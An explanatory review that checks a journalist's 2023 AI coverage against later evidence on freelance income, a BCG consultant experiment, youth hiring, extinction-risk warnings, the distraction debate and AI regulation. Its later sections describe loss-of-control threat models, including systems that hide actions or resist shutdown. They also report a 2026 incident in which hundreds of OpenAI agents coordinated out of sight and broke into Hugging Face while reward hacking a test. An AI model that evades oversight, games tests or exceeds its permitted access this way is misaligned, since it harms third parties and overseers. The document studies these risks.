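> effect = change in writers' work after ChatGPT − change in other freelancers' work over the same months

Hui and colleagues compared the writers with another group on the same website, so anything that affected both groups equally, such as a weak economy, cancels out. The comparison is fair only if the two groups would have followed the same path without ChatGPT, and they had moved similarly before its release. Relative to the other group, the writers' monthly jobs fell by 2% and their monthly earnings by 5.2%. The average freelancer in the data earned $171 a month on the site, so a 5.2% loss would be about $9. These estimates may be too low, since ChatGPT probably took some work from the comparison group as well. The data do not show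 whether the writers made up the money elsewhere, or who or what did the work they lost.

Thorbecke's summary of the study needs two corrections. She wrote that graphic designers had lost work within months of ChatGPT's release, but the result for designers comes from a separate test of the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney, starting in April 2022, before ChatGPT existed. She also wrote that the most skilled freelancers seemed to suffer most, but Hui and colleagues called their evidence for this only suggestive. Among writers, those with above-median past earnings lost an extra 2.9% of income, which was not statistically significant. In the image test, the extra loss was 14%, which was significant.

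The second study matches Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues' *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The researchers randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and some training in how to use it. About half the consultants had to invent a new shoe and plan its launch in 18 tasks, from proposing ideas to drafting a press release. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster. Human graders scored the answers from 1 to 10, and the average was 4.4 for consultants without AI, 5.7 for those with it and 5.9 for those who also had the training. The journal version gives an average improvement in quality of 32%, below the 40% that Thorbecke reported in 2023.

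She left out the results for the other half of the consultants, who had to use a spreadsheet and interview notes to advise a company on which of its brands had the most potential for growth. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the interviews contained details that changed the answer, and GPT-4 tended to miss them. The share of consultants who chose correctly was 84.5% without AI, 70.6% with GPT-4, and 60% with GPT-4 plus training. The consultants with AI also wrote recommendations that scored higher for coherence, so a client would have had more trouble spotting the wrong ones.

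Because the researchers designed this task to make GPT-4 fail without close supervision, the result does not show how often AI misleads consultants in ordinary work. GPT-4 also dates from early 2023, and later models may well read the interview notes properly. The lasting difficulty is that consultants could not easily tell when to trust the tool, because the two kinds of task looked about equally hard to them.

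The two studies are more compatible than they seem, since both results would follow if AI narrows the gap between average and excellent work. In the shoe task, the weaker half of the consultants improved most, and the freelancer results suggest that clients may have become less willing to pay extra for the best people. However, the consultants kept their jobs while the researchers measured their output, so their experiment cannot show what an employer would do with the time saved.

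### Young workers and hiring

The best evidence on employment now comes from payroll records, which do not depend on anyone's stated reasons for layoffs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used ADP payroll data covering 3.5 to 5 million US workers a month, up to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five equal groups by how many of their tasks a language model could do or help with. Since November 2022, employment had grown by about 6% across the whole sample and by about 4% in the group with the most such tasks. They found no sign of widespread job losses from AI.

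Workers aged 22 to 25 have fared much worse. Since 2022, their employment has fallen by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grown by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed jobs is now 19% lower than it would be if it had grown as it did in the rest, up from a gap of 15% in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap. The gap comes mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, and much less from layoffs, so even a perfect version of Challenger's count would miss most of it. Krishna's hiring pause was a better guide to what followed than the layoffs at Chegg and Dropbox.

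The economists do not say that AI caused the gap. Nolan pointed out in 2025 that entry-level hiring was falling while the US economy slowed and businesses held back over changing tariffs. Rising interest rates are another possible cause, because they hit technology companies hard just as ChatGPT appeared. But the gap remains when the economists leave out technology companies or allow for interest rates and remote work, and it has kept widening long after rates peaked. It is also concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them. Where they mostly use it to help with their own work, employment is flat or rising, as Wang would have expected.

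Other checks are less favourable. The gap shrinks when the economists account for how much education each occupation requires. This could mean that graduates are struggling for some other reason, or that AI is best at the textbook knowledge new graduates bring to a job. Some of the difference between occupations began before ChatGPT. The ADP sample also leans toward large employers, and the gap is smaller in national surveys. The economists warn in their 2026 summary of the research, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, that no single study can settle the question.

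Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found a similar pattern in France. In *Generative AI*, a post published by the Banque de France in October 2026, they reported that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations where AI can easily do or assist with the tasks. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent hires a year among people aged 21 to 29. Yet companies that use AI intensively do not employ significantly fewer people in total than other companies. Fewer contracts are also ending, which may be part of the explanation, since employers have fewer vacancies to fill when staff stay.

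## Extinction warnings, present harms and regulation

Thorbecke's article of 16 June 2023, *Forget about the AI apocalypse. The real dangers are already here*, begins with two events. On 16 May, Sam Altman testified before a Senate subcommittee, whose members asked him about misinformation, elections and lost jobs. On 30 May, he signed the extinction statement, which called for making "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, also signed it.

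Thorbecke pointed out that top executives were warning of human extinction from AI while racing to put it into products for billions of people. Elon Musk had told a television interviewer in April that AI could lead to "civilization destruction", yet he kept investing in it and wanted to build a rival to Google's and Microsoft's systems.

She asked two critics to explain this. Gary Marcus, who had testified beside Altman, said that "motives seemed to be mixed". He thought some executives were probably worried about what they had released, while others might be using "abstract possibilities" to draw attention away from more immediate problems such as misinformation. Emily Bender said companies might want people to overlook biased training data, the use of other people's work without permission, and the outsourcing of the worst of the data to low-paid workers abroad. She said companies might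 get away with this for longer if the public and regulators concentrated on "imaginary science fiction scenarios".

Bender also objected that executives who call AI very dangerous and say only they know how to control it are inviting regulators to depend on them. The people AI already harms, she argued, would have less say in the rules.

She and Alex Hanna, of the Distributed AI Research Institute, expanded the argument in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. The present harms they list include wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and discrimination in housing and health care. They also complained that too much AI research comes from companies or industry-funded academics, and that outsiders could not check OpenAI's claims about GPT-4 because the company would not describe its training data. This objection about research is better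 than the one about motives because it would hold even if every executive were sincere.

Microsoft sent Thorbecke a statement saying it was optimistic about AI and believed in using it responsibly. Google and OpenAI did not immediately reply. Nobody in the article argues that AI could cause human extinction.

The distraction argument appeared again on CNN on 31 October 2023, in Samantha Kelly's profile of OpenAI's chief executive, *Sam Altman warns AI could kill us all*. A note at the end credits Thorbecke as a contributor. The profile reuses several sentences from the June article almost word for word, along with a quotation from Bender, so it is not independent support for her view. It adds one new critic, the market analyst Rowan Curran, who called the AI apocalypse "speculative techno-mythology".

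### The case for taking extinction seriously

Thorbecke introduced the signatories as Altman "and others in the industry", though she also mentioned researchers. Many of the signatories were academics. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook. It also lists professors who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology. According to Fung, the idea for the statement came from David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Cambridge.

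A wish to protect AI companies does not easily explain why a climate scientist signed, and Hinton had already left his job at Google to warn about the technology. Some other people in the debate did have interests at stake. That October, the security expert Bruce Schneier, who had also signed, attributed some of the arguments about AI to potential business revenue and others to national security concerns (Schneier on Security, 2023). Marcus was probably right that motives were mixed, but mixed motives do not settle whether the danger is real.

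Dan Hendrycks, one of the organisers, said in the press release that governments and the industry should confront the risk to human existence as well as misinformation and malicious use. On Twitter he called it reckless to "exclusively prioritize present harms" and equally reckless to ignore them.

The argument for extinction risk starts from the way developers build these systems. They train a model on examples and feedback instead of programming its goals directly, so it may learn something other than what they intended. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. It had learned to go to that location rather than to collect the coin, and nobody could tell the difference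 during training.

This mistake did no damage, but a much more capable system with the wrong goal might hide what it was doing or resist being switched off in order to reach that goal. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for people to lose control of such a system. It must be able to escape human control, it must tend to use that ability, and somebody must have deployed it where it can do harm, such as with access to financial systems or power grids. Experts disagree about whether all three will ever hold. Some consider human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never develop the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

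Supporters of the warnings do not need to show that extinction is likely. *Big bang, low bar* replies to a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about AI doomsday. It appeals to the risk-management principle that the worse an outcome would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. By this standard, even a 1% chance of extinction would deserve serious work.

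But nobody knows whether the chance is 1%. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* collects estimates of an AI catastrophe that run up to 99.99%, and the people giving them do not all define catastrophe the same way. Hinton's estimate is 10% to 20%, but he told CNN that anyone offering such numbers is "just making a wild guess". The principle is a good reason to study the risk, but it gives little guidance on how much attention to divert from wrongful arrests, which are already happening.

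### Bender's question

Thorbecke ended the article by quoting Bender, who asked why executives don't "just stop" if they honestly believe AI could cause human extinction.

AI leaders who warn of extinction usually say that if they stopped, their competitors would carry on and the dangerous system would arrive anyway, perhaps a few months later and perhaps from a less careful company. Altman has long held a version of this view. Kelly quoted him telling CNN in 2015 that he slept better "knowing I can have some influence now". When Musk and others proposed a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems in 2023, Altman agreed that safety standards had to rise but said a pause was not the "optimal way" to do it. Some experts also wondered whether the people proposing the pause wanted to protect their own position in the market.

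The answer explains why a company might fear AI and keep building it. But every company can give the same answer about the others, so they can all be sincere and still produce what they fear. A company trapped in such a race should want a rule that stops every company at once. Its executives' requests to governments are therefore better evidence of their sincerity than whether the company stops alone.

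In August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. From 20 September to 1 October, it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access, as the company explained in November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. These pauses show that a leading company can stop on its own for a week or two and remain one, but not that it could do so for a year. OpenAI resumed work once it had tightened its controls, whereas Bender was asking about giving up the technology altogether.

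### Testing the distraction claim

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether talk of extinction makes people care less about present harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 participants in the United States, the second had 1,500 each in the United States and the United Kingdom, and the third had 4,800 in the United States.

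Three groups of participants read five news headlines with their opening lines, about AI as a catastrophic risk, its present harms or its benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* to keep the tone the same across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing certain outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, or how large their impact would be.

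If the distraction claim were right, the extinction headlines should have lowered people's ratings of present harms. The adjusted p-value in the table is roughly the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of tests. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as evidence of an effect.

| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
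|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the seven effects is negative. It just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, so it deserves some attention, but it disappeared in the larger third experiment. The headlines did raise ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on the five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Participants in the third experiment still considered present harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

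This is fairly good evidence against the claim as it applies to the public, although reading five headlines once is much less exposure than months of coverage. It does not test Bender's claim about regulators. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, accepts the result for individuals but leaves open whether extinction warnings affect political agendas, funding or regulatory attention. A survey participant can be very worried about both kinds of risk, but a legislature has limited time and has to choose between them.

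Some evidence suggests that the warnings changed the discussion in Washington. IDDP's *Federal Legislative Proposals Pertaining to Generative AI (118th)* (2023) described the division of AI's dangers into "near-term" and "existential" risks as the major shift of the previous few months. Bills in the previous Congress had mostly addressed issues such as discrimination, privacy and manipulation. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress wants to regulate AI. Big Tech is eager to help* (2023), OpenAI was arguing for rules to prevent a threat to humanity's existence, and Altman had recently met at least 100 lawmakers. This evidence does not show that attention to extinction in Congress caused any bill on discrimination to fail.

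European legislators kept working on present harms. On 14 June 2023, two days before Thorbecke's article, the European Parliament passed its draft of the AI Act. The Atlantic Council's *The world’s regulatory superpower is taking on a regulatory nightmare* (2023) reported that the draft concentrated on biometric surveillance and on disclosure rules for generative AI. Work on the law had begun years earlier, so a statement issued two weeks before the vote could hardly have redirected it.

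Artists and authors also stayed focused on the use of their work. In *Big AI to humanity*, Butterick (2026) counts 142 US copyright cases over generative AI, including eight in which he represents the plaintiffs. In one case, the US government has supported the companies' argument that training on copyrighted work is fair use. Companies may therefore keep the benefits of what Bender called data theft, but through an open legal dispute.

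### The break-in at Hugging Face

When Bender spoke of science fiction in 2023, the examples of AI escaping its developers' control were mostly hypothetical. In July 2026, agents built by OpenAI (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents had coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board.

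The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) cited METR's findings that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 of them attacked Hugging Face over six days. They were looking for ways to get past the hacking test. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had not known the attack was happening.

The agents were trying to do well on a test, and METR did not find a plan to seize power. But the extinction argument requires only that a capable system pursue the wrong goal in ways its developers did not intend and cannot see, whether or not it wants power. In this case there were hundreds of such systems. Researchers call the underlying problem reward hacking, which means finding a way to score well without doing what the test's designers wanted.

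The break-in also made part of the *International AI Safety Report* out of date. In February, Bengio and colleagues had concluded from evidence published before December 2025 that current systems could not cause a loss of control. They wrote that agents reliably failed on longer tasks and that behaviour such as evading oversight had appeared only in laboratories, in rudimentary forms. Five months later, agents kept up a coordinated attack on a real company for days. The wider conclusion still stands because OpenAI regained control, and the report defines loss of control as a situation in which doing so is impossible or extremely costly.

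Butterick dislikes the science-fiction framing as much as Bender does. He thinks stories about rogue AI designing a supervirus spread fear without helping anyone make policy. But he accepts that AI systems can hack their way out of confinement, and says this is "already happening".

Bender (2026) continues to criticize the vocabulary in *Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that the term "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies and that talk of thinking machines relies on the public's familiarity with fiction. She may be right about the term, but Hugging Face's security problem was the same whether or not the software behind it could think.

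The incident also makes it harder to separate present harms from future ones. Systems already in use broke into a real company, and the break-in is also evidence about what more capable systems might do. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) propose a way to prepare for both. They expect AI to transform society, but at a pace that depends more on people and organisations than on what the models can do. They want many kinds of defence and consider resilience, the ability of institutions to withstand and recover from shocks, the most neglected.

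Better protection for hospitals and power grids would help against both criminals using AI today and runaway AI agents later. A government could therefore pay for it without deciding which side was right in the 2023 debate, but it would not help the workers who sort through training data.

### Altman's proposals and the laws that followed

Thorbecke does not appear to have written a separate story on Altman's hearing or on the AI Act. In her June article, she used the hearing to support Bender's warning about regulators. She wrote that Altman "appeared to win over Washington" by echoing lawmakers' concerns and making suggestions, but did not say what he suggested.

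Altman had asked for "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale", according to Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence*. The agency could take a licence away from a developer that broke its safety standards. He also wanted independent audits and tests for dangerous abilities, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape onto other computers. DW's *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony* adds that he suggested labelling and international coordination.

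These proposals would have restricted OpenAI itself, and a company that wanted regulators simply to trust it would not ask for independent audits. Bender's concern still applies to the details, because Altman offered to supply the subcommittee with more tests for the agency to use. Licences can also protect large companies from new competitors that cannot afford the paperwork. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, went much further and told NBC that "there's no one in the government who can get it right", as Gulf News reported, though he thought the industry roughly could.

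The Democrat Richard Durbin and the Republican Lindsey Graham were among the senators who supported an AI agency at the hearing, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Congress has not created one. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of powerful systems that posed national security, economic or health risks to share safety test results with the government before release. Brookings warned that policies made by the executive branch alone were "subject to the whims of the next president". President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

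When Altman returned to the Senate that May, he said the country needed to "keep doing the things that have worked for so long", which Fortune (2025) contrasted with his earlier call for licences. The hearing was about winning the AI race, so he was answering different questions. Even so, if he believed that only a common rule could slow a dangerous race, the hearing was a good opportunity to ask for one again.

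By September 2026, Congress was again discussing the risk of human extinction from AI. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, had resigned and accused the leading developers of "gambling with our lives". Representative Ted Lieu renewed his call for an AI kill switch, and Senator Bernie Sanders, who had already proposed banning superintelligence, arranged a briefing for senators. Coxon's warning is harder to dismiss as lobbying because he resigned when he made it.

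ChatGPT took European Union legislators by surprise in 2023, according to *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024). Negotiators still reached a deal on the AI Act that December, a deal that *European regulators agree to landmark regulation of AI tools like ChatGPT* (Deutsch, 2023) described as hard-fought. The European Parliament approved the Act on 13 March 2024.

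According to GZERO Media (2024), the law requires companies that make generative AI models to share some information about how they train them, sets stricter rules for the most powerful models and for uses in sensitive areas such as policing, and imposes steep penalties on companies that break it. The disclosure requirement partly answers Bender's complaint about hidden data. The duties for makers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and many of the rules for sensitive uses were due to follow later.
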